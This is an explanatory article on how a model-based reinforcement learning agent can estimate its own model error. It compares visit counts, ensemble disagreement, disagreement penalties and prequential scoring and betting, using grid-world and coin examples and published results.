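# Can a Model-Based Agent Estimate Its Own Model Error Without Ground Truth?

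## What the agent can observe and what it cannot

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and collects rewards. A model-based agent also learns a model of its surroundings, which predicts the probability of each possible next state from the current state and a chosen action. To plan, the agent runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and takes the first action of the best sequence. When the model is learned from limited experience, some of its predictions will be wrong, and a plan that relies on them may fail. Researchers disagree on whether the agent can identify these errors from its own experience alone.

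For example, Lopes, Lang and colleagues (2012) used a small grid world with 25 states, or cells, in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and stop. Reaching the goal cell earns a reward of 1, and several other cells carry a penalty of 0.1. In some cells the actions have unpredictable effects, so "right" may leave the agent where it was or move it somewhere else. The shortest path to the goal runs through these unpredictable cells, but the best path goes around them. The agent can work this out only if its estimates of where each action leads in those cells, and how often, are roughly correct.

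In a world this small, the agent can learn its model by counting. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland et al., 2020), a survey of the field, gives the usual rule, which is to divide the number of times a next state followed a given state and action by the number of times the agent took that action there. Suppose the agent has chosen "right" ten times in one slippery cell, and has moved right seven times, stayed put twice and slid down once. Its model then gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the model is off by 0.1 on two of the three outcomes, but the ten observed results are consistent with both sets of probabilities.

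### Why a planner needs to know its model error

A planner searches for high predicted reward, so it tends to find errors that inflate the prediction. If the model overestimates the chance of crossing the slippery cells, the planner picks routes through them because they look good. Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing learned models, treats it as the central weakness of the model-based approach.

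Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, formally define a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another while the true probabilities rank them the other way round. They prove that every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true probabilities do, or either the model or the true probabilities give every policy the same value. This holds over the set of all policies, and even over the set of nearly optimal ones.

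The further ahead the agent plans, the larger the reversal can be. Its planning horizon is usually set by a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so the agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measure the gap between model and truth by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the slippery cell that distance is 0.1. If no cell had a larger distance and rewards lay between 0 and 1, their formula would allow a reversal of up to 4.7 out of a maximum return of 10 at γ = 0.9, and up to 91 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, and most wrong models will do less damage.

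The location of a model's errors matters as well as their size. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built an 8 by 8 grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, of which six are relevant to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are irrelevant, such as a colour and some drifting objects. The team made its models by adding noise to the true transition rule, so it could choose which numbers had errors. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal 97% of the time using the model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers, but 37% of the time using the one with noise mainly on the relevant numbers. A single average error for the whole model is therefore of limited use to a planner.

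The agent can also use the same information to explore. If it can devote some of its actions to improving the model, it should take them where the model is poor. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) describes a robot that receives an extra reward for entering regions where its model is uncertain. The idea also applies to large models. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and found that its failures clustered where training data were sparse. They then had the agent carry out the action sequences for which warning signals computed from the model predicted failure. As few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to environments it had not been trained on.

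### The outcome and the probabilities behind it

After each action, the agent sees only the next state. When it chooses "right" in the slippery cell, it sees whether it moved right or slid down, but it never sees the true probability, 0.8. "Without ground truth" here means without access to these true probabilities. In much of machine learning, "ground truth" instead means the correct answer to a single case, and the agent does have that, since each step gives it an outcome to compare with its forecast. But it has no true probability to compare with its own estimate of 0.7. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a robot has to estimate the mismatch between its model and the world through a proxy, because nobody can measure it directly.

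The obvious proxy for model error is forecast error. The standard score is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the model assigned 0.7 to a move to the right and 0.1 to a slide, the log loss is 0.357 nats when the agent moves right and 2.303 nats when it slides. The loss is zero for an outcome that the model predicted with certainty.

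Now fix one state and action, and write p for the true probabilities of the next state and q for the model's. Averaged over the outcomes that the world produces, the log loss is

expected log loss = − Σ p(s′) log q(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Since log q(s′) equals log p(s′) minus log [p(s′)/q(s′)], the sum splits in two:

expected log loss = Σ p(s′) log [p(s′)/q(s′)] + [− Σ p(s′) log p(s′)]

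The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the model to the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The second part is the entropy of p, and q does not appear in it. A perfect model would still incur this loss, because the outcomes are random. So:

**expected log loss = model error (KL divergence) + noise floor (entropy)**

Lopes and colleagues use this identity for their grid-world agent, but note that the agent does not know the entropy, because it depends on the true distribution. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the identity as one case of a rule that covers all proper losses, which are losses that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting the true probabilities. Squared error, for example, splits the same way, so switching to another proper loss does not help the agent.

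In the slippery cell, the expected loss is 0.677 nats, of which 0.639 is noise and 0.038 is model error. If the agent averaged its losses over thousands of further attempts without updating the model, it would get very close to 0.677, but it couldn't tell from that average how much was model error.

Two simpler cases show how complete the confusion can be. In the first, the agent flips a fair coin, and its model gives heads and tails a 50% chance each. In the second, the agent presses a switch that always turns on the same lamp, but its model gives each of two lamps a 50% chance of turning on.

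| Case | Expected log loss | Model error | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, predicted at 50/50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Fixed outcome, predicted at 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The coin model is perfect and the switch model captures almost nothing about the switch, yet both have the same loss on every trial. Each model assigns probability one half to every outcome, so the loss is always −log 0.5, or 0.693.

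The coin's outcomes vary, however, while the switch always lights the same lamp, so an agent that tallies outcomes will soon correct the model of the switch. But a tally needs a *revisit*, meaning a second independent outcome from exactly the same state and action. Revisits are common when the state is one of 25 cells and rare when it is a camera image. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the example without revisits. A model may predict 50% heads because the coin is fair or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases, and if each coin is flipped only once, the record of flips looks the same in both cases.

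The noise floor also depends on what the state records. Suppose one cell is wet half the time, and "right" works with probability 0.9 when it is dry and 0.1 when it is wet. If the state leaves out the wetness, "right" works with probability 0.5 and the noise floor is 0.693 nats. If the state includes it, the noise floor drops to 0.325 nats. These probabilities come from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, who conclude that "irreducible" noise is irreducible only relative to what the forecaster observes. Here, the true probabilities are always those conditional on the agent's own description of the state.

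### Measuring prediction error fairly

Even the total on the left of the identity takes some care to estimate, because a model tends to score better on the outcomes it was fitted to than on new ones. The simple remedy is held-out testing, which fits the model to some of the outcomes and scores it on the rest. An agent with only ten outcomes has few to spare, but leave-one-out cross-validation lets it use all ten. This method removes one outcome, refits the model to the other nine, and records the loss on the one removed. It repeats this for every outcome and averages the losses. In the slippery cell, a model refitted without the only slide would give slides probability zero, so its loss on the removed slide would be infinite. To avoid this, learners commonly start each count above zero. If every count starts at one, the model's loss on its own ten outcomes is 0.82 nats and the leave-one-out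 estimate is 0.98 nats.

The cross-validation estimate tends to be slightly high, because each refit has less data than the real model. The agent needs the error of its own model, and cross-validation estimates something slightly different. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that it estimates the average error of models fitted to many data sets like this one better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. Its usual error bars can also be too narrow. In one of their simulations, with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. More data reduces most of these problems, but it doesn't remove the noise floor, which is part of the held-out loss as it is of any other loss.

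### Where the views divide

How much an agent can infer from its losses also depends on whether the world is stationary and whether the model class is misspecified. A world is *stationary* if its true probabilities do not change over time. If somebody polishes the floor halfway through, the earlier counts no longer reflect the current slip probability. A model class is *misspecified* if it does not contain the truth. If the slip probability varies across the grid but all the agent's models assume a single value, the agent will settle on the best compromise, and more data will not remove the remaining error. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) therefore distinguishes between the truth, the best model in the class, and the model the agent has learned.

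Researchers have taken four views of what the agent can do about its model error:

- It can go by how much data it has for each state and action, or by ensemble disagreement, the spread of predictions among several models trained on the same data.
- It can commit to forecasts before the outcomes are known and keep score.
- It can watch its learning progress, the fall in prediction error that the latest experience produced, as Lopes and colleagues propose.
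- It can do nothing informative without assumptions about the world. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, supplies the main theorem behind this view.

The disagreement comes down to three questions, the first of which is whether the agent can tell noise from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but can look the word up in a dictionary, while nothing settles the coin flip in advance. An agent that confuses noise with ignorance can get stuck watching television static, which stays unpredictable however long it watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) takes its title from this old failure.

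Must a model that has stopped changing be accurate? If so, the agent can stop exploring where its loss has levelled off. Can the agent tell noise from a change in the world? A run of unexpected outcomes in a familiar cell may be chance, or the floor may have changed since the agent learned it.

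## Judging error from the amount of data and from disagreement between models

An agent that doesn't know the noise floor can judge its model's error by the amount of data behind the model instead of by the log loss. Its probabilities for the slippery cell will be rough after ten attempts but close to the true ones after ten thousand, however random the cell is.

If K next states are possible and the agent has taken the action n times, a standard result in statistics puts the average KL divergence of a model learned by counting at about (K − 1)/(2n) nats when n is large. For the three outcomes in the slippery cell, that is 0.01 nats after 100 attempts and 0.001 after 1,000. The formula does not include the noise floor, so the agent can calculate its expected model error from K and n alone. This is an average over possible histories, and an agent with an unlucky history will have a larger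 error.

### Counting visits

The best-known algorithm of this kind is R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002). The agent starts with an optimistic model, in which every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, and uses it to plan its actions. Once the agent has tried an action in a state m times, it treats that state-action pair as known and replaces the optimistic entry with the reward and probabilities it has observed. The agent explores because unknown pairs look so rewarding that it keeps planning to reach them. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that it reaches a near-optimal average reward in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

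The guarantee needs a very large m. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a world with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, where the agent should come within 0.1 of the best achievable value with 90% probability. In this example m is above one million, so trying each of the 50 state-action pairs m times would take more than 50 million steps. Ordinary sampling error explains only part of this. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, 150 attempts are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, and about 15,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The guarantee needs more because errors add up over many steps of planning, the estimates for all 50 pairs must be accurate at once, and the guarantee must hold even in the worst possible world of that size.

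A Bayesian agent needs no threshold. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the models it considers possible, and updates it after each outcome to get a posterior. In a world with a finite number of states, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which amounts to starting the tally for each outcome above zero. If the agent starts the three tallies for the slippery cell at one and then sees seven moves right, two stays and one slide, its tallies become 8, 3 and 2. It therefore estimates the probability of a move right as 8/13, or 0.62. The posterior also gives a standard deviation for this estimate, which serves as an error bar. After these ten attempts it is 0.13, so the true value of 0.8 is 1.4 standard deviations above the estimate. After a hundred attempts in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 0.045.

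An ideal Bayesian agent would also plan for what it could learn from each action, but computing that plan is intractable except in very restricted cases. Kolter and Ng replaced it with a bonus in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*. Their agent plans with the average model under the posterior, and adds β/(1 + c) to the reward for an action it has taken c times in the current state. For a planning horizon of H steps, the proof uses β = 2H². With H = 10, the bonus is 200 for an untried action, 18 after ten attempts and 0.2 after a thousand. After a polynomial number of steps, this agent does almost as well as the ideal Bayesian one. The guarantee is weaker than the one for R-MAX, because the ideal agent has the same prior and a bad prior misleads both.

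Neither method considers how well the model has predicted past outcomes. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts in each of two cells. In one, its model gave probability 0.9 to each outcome just before it happened, and in the other only 0.1. R-MAX treats both cells alike, and the bonus is β/11 in both. Lopes and colleagues raise this objection before they propose their own measure. A good reply is that in a stationary world, with a sound prior and a separate tally for each state and action, the tallies contain all the information the outcomes provide about the true probabilities. Bad forecasts then come from noise, or from early guesses that the agent has since corrected, and they add no information beyond the tallies.

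Tallies depend on the agent revisiting states, which is rare when a state is a list of joint angles or a camera image. The agent can instead use the density of nearby data. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), which deals with taking patients off heart pumps, assumes that model error grows as this density falls. How fast it grows depends on the model class and on how smooth the true dynamics are, and the agent cannot observe that smoothness. The link between data and error, which was a theorem in the grid world, is an assumption about the environment here.

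### How an ensemble works

An ensemble gives an error estimate without counts or distances. It works as follows:

1. Train several models on the same data, starting each from different random weights.
2. Give all of them the same state and action.
3. Average their predicted next states.
4. Measure how far the individual predictions lie from the average.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual formula for the last step:

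u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here f_m is the prediction of model m, μ is the average prediction, and M is the number of models. If five models predict a robot's next position as 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, then u is 0.004. If they predict 1, 2, 0, 3 and −1, the average is still 1 but u is 2.

This method is attractive because it also gives an estimate for places the agent has never visited. Training pushes the models towards similar predictions where there are data, but elsewhere their predictions depend on their random starting weights. Similarly, two straight lines that cross in the middle of the data, at x = 0.5, with slopes of 0.9 and 1.1, differ by only 0.1 at x = 1 but by 1.9 at x = 10. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theorem on when the spread of the models' predictions stays above zero away from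 the training data. It also proves that the spread rises and falls with how much information an outcome would provide about which model is right.

Some simple algebra shows what ensemble disagreement can and cannot establish. For any true average next state,

**average squared error of the models = squared error of their mean + disagreement**

This holds without any assumptions. If the disagreement is 2, the models' average squared error is at least 2, and the agent knows this without seeing the truth. It cannot observe the other term, the squared error of the mean. If the models' errors were independent and centred on zero, this term would be about u/(M − 1), or a quarter of the disagreement for five models, and the agent could calculate it. But if all the models err in the same direction, the term can be any size.

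In robotics, each model usually predicts a bell curve for the next state, with a mean and a variance. Frauenknecht and colleagues treat the variances as noise in the world and the disagreement between the models as ignorance, which would vanish with unlimited data. Many versions also train each model on a different random resample of the data. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, found this unnecessary in a driving simulator, because random starting weights made the models different enough. They also found that five models did better than three, with no further gain from using ten.

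### Planning with a penalty for disagreement

The natural way to discourage a planner from exploiting errors in its model is to subtract the estimated error from the predicted reward. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out what this penalty could guarantee in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set. Model exploitation is especially harmful there because the agent collects no new experience that could correct the errors its policy has found.

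Suppose the error estimate u(s, a) is never smaller than the true distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. Yu and colleagues train the policy inside the model on the reward r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards. They prove that no policy earns more in this penalised model than it would in the real world. They also prove that the trained policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total error estimate the other policy accumulates. The trained policy should therefore do about as well as the behaviour that produced the data, since the model is most accurate for that behaviour.

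All this requires an error estimate that is never smaller than the true error, and Yu and colleagues write that "we do not have a true admissible error estimator". Instead, they use the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Strictly speaking, this estimates noise rather than disagreement between models, and they say it has no theoretical guarantee. The user also has to choose λ, which should be larger if u underestimates the true error, but the agent cannot know whether it does.

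The penalty still helped. In one test, the team gave the agent recordings of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded it for jumping. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809 on the new task. A policy trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and one trained with it scored 4,017. In another test, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle. The policy trained without the penalty scored 14, and the one trained with it scored 2,531.

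*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that such penalties are still the usual practice and that poor uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies worse. Other methods use disagreement to decide when to stop simulating. Frauenknecht and colleagues end a simulated trajectory when disagreement passes a threshold or when small uncertainties have added up over many steps. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller.

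### Comparing the estimates with the true error

A good score doesn't show that the error estimate was right, since a crude penalty may be enough to keep a policy away from situations the model predicts badly. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimated error directly with actual error. The agent could not have done this, but the researchers could because they had the simulator that had produced the data. They tested five ways of turning an ensemble into an error estimate on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

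In the first test, the team trained the models on data from one policy and tested them on data from other policies. The second test recreated model exploitation. The team trained policies inside the model with no penalty and picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They ran these policies in the model, recorded the error estimates at every step, and then loaded each state and action into the real simulator to see what would have happened. The scores are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if the estimate puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation.

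| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two models | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (as in MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
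| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

To compute the variance of log-likelihoods, the agent draws a next state from one model and measures how much the models' probabilities for that state differ. The leave-one-out measure compares one model's bell curve with the combined curve of the others. Both measures come from published methods, but they give almost no information about the error in HalfCheetah. Lu and colleagues suspect that they depend too heavily on the exact shape of the predicted curves. An ensemble therefore does not guarantee a useful estimate, and without a simulator it would be hard to tell which formula to trust.

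The ensemble standard deviation did best for both robots, but in HalfCheetah its score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 once policies were exploiting the model, which is when error estimates matter most for planning. Lu and colleagues did not test a policy trained with the penalty, but the drop might be larger there because training would also favor errors on which the models agree.

They also tested whether the estimates could identify the worst errors. When they compared a step from the worst tenth with one from the rest, the ensemble standard deviation was higher for the worse step 90% of the time. It was worse at identifying the steps furthest from the training data, at 79%. Some predictions far from the data were accurate, and the models tended to agree on them. This favours disagreement over density, which would have marked all those predictions as doubtful.

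These results have two limits. The ensemble standard deviation combines disagreement with the noise that each model predicts, so the correlations cannot be attributed to disagreement alone. The simulated robots are also deterministic, so the noise floor is zero and prediction error equals model error. The experiment therefore could not test whether the estimates would still work in a random environment.

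### Measurements in current models

Research has since moved to larger models, many of which predict from camera images. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published model of a four-legged robot that uses an ensemble of five members. Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement among the members had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. It also ranked the errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

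The spread was far too small, however. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of errors would be smaller than it, but only 4.6% were. To match the errors, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps, so no single multiplier works. A separate multiplier for each forecast length, fitted to some real trajectories and tested on others, brought the share close to 68%. When Singh trained models and tested them on unseen recordings, the same correction succeeded in only 72 of 180 checks. An agent can therefore use disagreement to decide where to explore first, but not to estimate how wrong a plan might be. Singh's results cover one robot with one gait.

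Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether disagreement between models still ranks their errors correctly away from the training data. The five models were predictors trained separately on top of the same image-processing network. When the simulated robot behaved much as it had in training, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error. Under random actions the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the case for ensembles, because an agent has no counts to use instead when behaviour is unfamiliar.

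The result does not hold for every model. In two other model families, Vakalis found correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 between disagreement and error over a range of situations and actions. Distance from the training data did worse in both, at 0.52 and 0.14, and combining it with disagreement gave a slightly worse ranking than disagreement alone. So density is no better a guide to error here than in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

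Ensemble disagreement can also be a poor guide to error in long forecasts. Dreamer, a widely used design for learning from images, compresses each image into a short internal description and predicts how that description will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran Dreamer models for 50 steps from the states where an ensemble disagreed most, then replayed the same actions in the simulator. Disagreement soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the gap between the predicted body positions and those in the simulator kept growing. The forecasts had drifted back towards situations that were common in training, where the ensemble members agree on what comes next, even though the robot in the simulator was in a different situation. The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the robot was doing well in the familiar situations.

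Ensembles that predict physical quantities such as joint angles behaved differently. Their forecasts from unfamiliar states became highly unstable and disagreement stayed high, so the agent had a warning. Other measurements fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues and Singh found high correlations in models of physical quantities, while the weakest result came from a model of image features. However, the evidence comes from only a handful of simulated robots, which is too few to establish the pattern.

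Results from Liu and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They added five small predictors to a Dreamer agent and used the predictors' disagreement both to reward exploration and to discard imagined trajectories in which disagreement was unusually high in at least a quarter of the steps. The average score in the driving simulator rose from 375 to 476. They also found that disagreement grows steadily over an imagined trajectory, whereas Berger and colleagues saw it stay flat or fall. Differences in what the ensembles predict and how the agents explore may explain this discrepancy. Liu and colleagues call disagreement a practical proxy for reliability but never compare it with the true error, so their scores show that the filter is useful but not whether it is accurate.

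### The assumptions behind counts and ensembles

A Bayesian error bar is only as reliable as the prior. Suppose the agent starts with tallies of 980, 10 and 10 in the slippery cell, as if it had seen "right" succeed 980 times in 1,000. After its ten real attempts, it still estimates the probability at 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The true value is 0.8, nearly 40 standard deviations away. More attempts would eventually correct the estimate, but until then the agent reports high confidence in a wrong number. Ensembles have a prior too, but it is implicit in the network's design and random starting weights, which determine how the models extend beyond the data.

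Both methods also need a stationary environment. Visit counts never decrease, so an R-MAX agent will still treat a cell as known after someone polishes the floor and changes how the agent moves there. Similarly, the models in an ensemble trained before the change will still agree on the old outcomes.

The model class must contain the true dynamics. A separate tally for each state and action always meets this condition in a stationary world, which is why the theorems for the grid are so strong. A neural network may not meet it. Frauenknecht and colleagues claim that disagreement indicates model error, provided there is "sufficient model capacity". If the class does not contain the true dynamics, disagreement can fall to zero while model error remains.

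Finally, disagreement can reveal error only if the models in an ensemble err in different ways. In the robot model that Singh tested, the five members share 89% of their parameters, so they can only disagree about information that the shared part of the network passes on. Singh trained ensembles with shared networks and with fully separate ones, and compared them at one step on a small set of unseen trajectories. The squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied with a shared network and 2.6 times with five separate networks. Separate training therefore made the spread underestimate the error by much less, but did not eliminate the problem.

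## Judging error by scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Counts and ensembles don't measure how accurate the model's past forecasts were. An agent can measure this by committing to a forecast before each outcome arrives and keeping a running score. In *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging all statistical methods this way and called the approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

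### The prequential approach

The agent fits its model to everything it has seen so far, gives probabilities for the next outcome, observes it and records the loss. It then adds the outcome to its data and repeats. The main rule, which Dawid calls "no peeping" in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, is that an outcome must never influence its own forecast.

In the slippery cell, an agent that starts each tally at one gives every possible first outcome a probability of one third, so its first loss is 1.10 nats. Its average loss over all ten attempts is 1.01 nats, whatever order the outcomes came in. The leave-one-out estimate for the same data was 0.98 nats. The prequential figure is higher because it includes early forecasts made with almost no data. It measures how well the agent has forecast so far, so the current model may be better than this average.

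*Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, states the principle behind the method, which is that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Suppose two weather forecasters have given the same probabilities every day for a year, one using a physics simulation and the other going by instinct. They should get the same score, even though they might have disagreed if the weather had been different. Many standard significance tests break this rule because they depend on what the forecaster would have predicted after other outcomes, which a forecaster who works day by day may be unable to say.

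The best argument for this view is that it requires little. The agent can score a tally, a neural network or an ensemble in the same way, without revisits, a reliable prior or a model class that contains the truth. Overfitting and oversimplifying both raise the loss on later outcomes, so the agent needs no separate correction for either. Nobody will ever find out whether an estimate of model error was right, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid also questions the point of estimating such quantities.

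### How the noise floor cancels

A running score for one model still includes the noise floor. But if the agent scores two models on the same outcomes, both losses include the same noise floor, and subtracting one from the other removes it. For a state and action with true probabilities p, and models A and B with probabilities a and b:

expected loss of B − expected loss of A
= [KL(p‖b) + entropy(p)] − [KL(p‖a) + entropy(p)]
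= KL(p‖b) − KL(p‖a)

**The average difference in log loss therefore estimates the difference in model error.** After each outcome s′, the agent can compute log a(s′) − log b(s′) without knowing p. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, prove that the average of these differences converges to the true average difference in model error, even if p changes at every step.

They show that the same cancellation works for squared error but not for the absolute difference between two probabilities. This matters for planning because the exploitation formula uses total variation distance, which is built from absolute differences and can rank two models differently from KL divergence. If the true chance of a slide is 0.1, an estimate of 0.01 is closer in total variation than an estimate of 0.2 (0.09 against 0.10), but its KL divergence is about four times as large (0.144 nats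 against 0.037).

### Two models of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Model A gives heads a probability of 60%, and model B gives it 50%. The model errors are 0.022 nats for A and 0.082 for B. The noise floor is 0.611 nats, so the expected losses are 0.632 and 0.693, a gap of 0.061.

On each toss, the agent records how much B's loss exceeds A's. This is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182 nats, for heads and ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223 nats, for tails. These differences average 0.061 and have a standard deviation of 0.186. After 40 tosses, the standard error of the average is 0.186/√40, or 0.029, so the average difference is about twice its standard error. Similar models take many more tosses to separate. The agent would need about 34,000 tosses to distinguish an estimate of 69% from the correct 70% to the same standard.

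If the agent knows that every toss has the same chance of heads, it can also keep a tally. The share of heads will approach 70%, and the agent can then work out both models' errors. Comparing the models' losses doesn't require this knowledge, but without it the agent learns only the difference between their errors. Suppose instead that each toss uses a new coin, and that 70% of the coins have two heads while the rest have two tails. Markings on each coin show which kind it is, but neither model uses them. The agent still sees about 70% heads, and each model's average loss is the same as before.

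| World | Noise floor | Error of A | Error of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, 70% heads | 0.611 | 0.022 | 0.082 | 0.061 |
| New coin each toss, 70% double-headed | 0 | 0.632 | 0.693 | 0.061 |

Model A is close to perfect in the first world and barely better than guessing in the second. In both worlds, the agent can tell that A is better than B, but not how good either model is.

Since A's error cannot be negative, the gap means that B's error must be at least 0.061 nats, apart from sampling error. A better model in A's place would raise this minimum, and a perfect one would raise it to B's full error. But no comparison between models provides a maximum, which cautious planning requires. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from predicted rewards, and the guarantee behind it requires an error estimate that is never too small.

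Lai and colleagues can estimate the average squared error if they can sort the forecasts into groups that each share the same true probability and contain at least two outcomes. This requires the agent to revisit states, which is rare outside small worlds like the grid.

### Comparing forecasters when nothing repeats

Baseball is a good test of the method because no game happens twice under the same conditions. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) used squared error to compare win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those implied by Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onwards, their 95% interval showed that the betting odds had been better on average. The interval did not measure how close either forecaster was to the true chances.

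Their method allows the true probabilities to change from game to game, and even to depend on the forecasts. It also allows for repeated checking. An agent that checks the scores after every outcome, and stops as soon as the gap exceeds two standard errors, will pick a winner by luck far more than 5% of the time. Choe and Ramdas construct a sequence of intervals, one for each outcome, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average gap up to that point. Their main results need scores with a fixed upper limit. Log loss has no such limit if a model can give an outcome zero probability, so they provide other methods for it.

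An agent can also compare models only on the forecasts that matter to its task. In the grid world, it might compare two models only in the slippery cells, where a mistake would change the route. Choe and Ramdas extend their method to such selections, provided that the agent decides before seeing the outcome whether a forecast will count.

### Testing by betting

Glenn Shafer turns the comparison into a betting game in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). The model being tested sets the odds. If its probabilities are right, every bet at those odds has an expected profit of zero. The agent starts with an imaginary dollar, places each bet before the outcome is known and never risks more than it has.

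If the agent has a rival model, it can test a model by betting so that each outcome multiplies its money by the rival's probability divided by the tested model's. Suppose it tests B against A, starting with $1. Heads multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and tails by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 28 heads in 40 tosses, the agent has $11.33, and after 70 heads in 100 it has about $430. The logarithm of the money equals B's total log loss minus A's, so the bets provide the same evidence as the scores.

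Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 may deserve attention, and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 may be conclusive. If B's probabilities were right, the chance of the money ever reaching $100 would be at most 1%, no matter when the agent chose to stop. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Choe and Ramdas also use for their intervals.

The agent learns much less when the bet loses money. If it tests A against B, the same 40 tosses reduce the dollar to 9 cents. This bet gives no evidence against A, even though A is wrong. Testing A against a model that gave heads a probability of 70% would have turned the dollar into $2.37 over those tosses, and into about $650 after 210 heads in 300. Shafer therefore recommends trying a rather different bet after a low betting score, since the low score does not by itself support the model.

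How much an agent learns from its model outscoring rival models depends on which rivals it tested. In the world of double-headed and double-tailed coins, a model that always gave heads 70% would outscore every other fixed probability in the long run, yet its model error would be 0.611 nats. Only a rival that used the markings could reveal this error. Ensemble members that share most of their network are therefore poor rivals for one another. The agent can also compare its model with an earlier version of that model, as measures of learning progress do.

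Economists have found a similar difference between testing one expert and comparing two. An expert who knows nothing can pass any test of a single forecaster by choosing forecasts strategically. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that comparing two experts avoids this problem. If one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple reputation-based test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time.

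### From past scores to future forecasts

Dawid describes the basic idea as assessing future predictive performance by past performance. The scores alone cannot justify that inference. Choe and Ramdas's intervals cover only the forecasts already made, and the model that has scored better so far may do worse later. This is a particular concern for an agent that plans, because a new plan may lead to states where neither model's forecasts have been scored.

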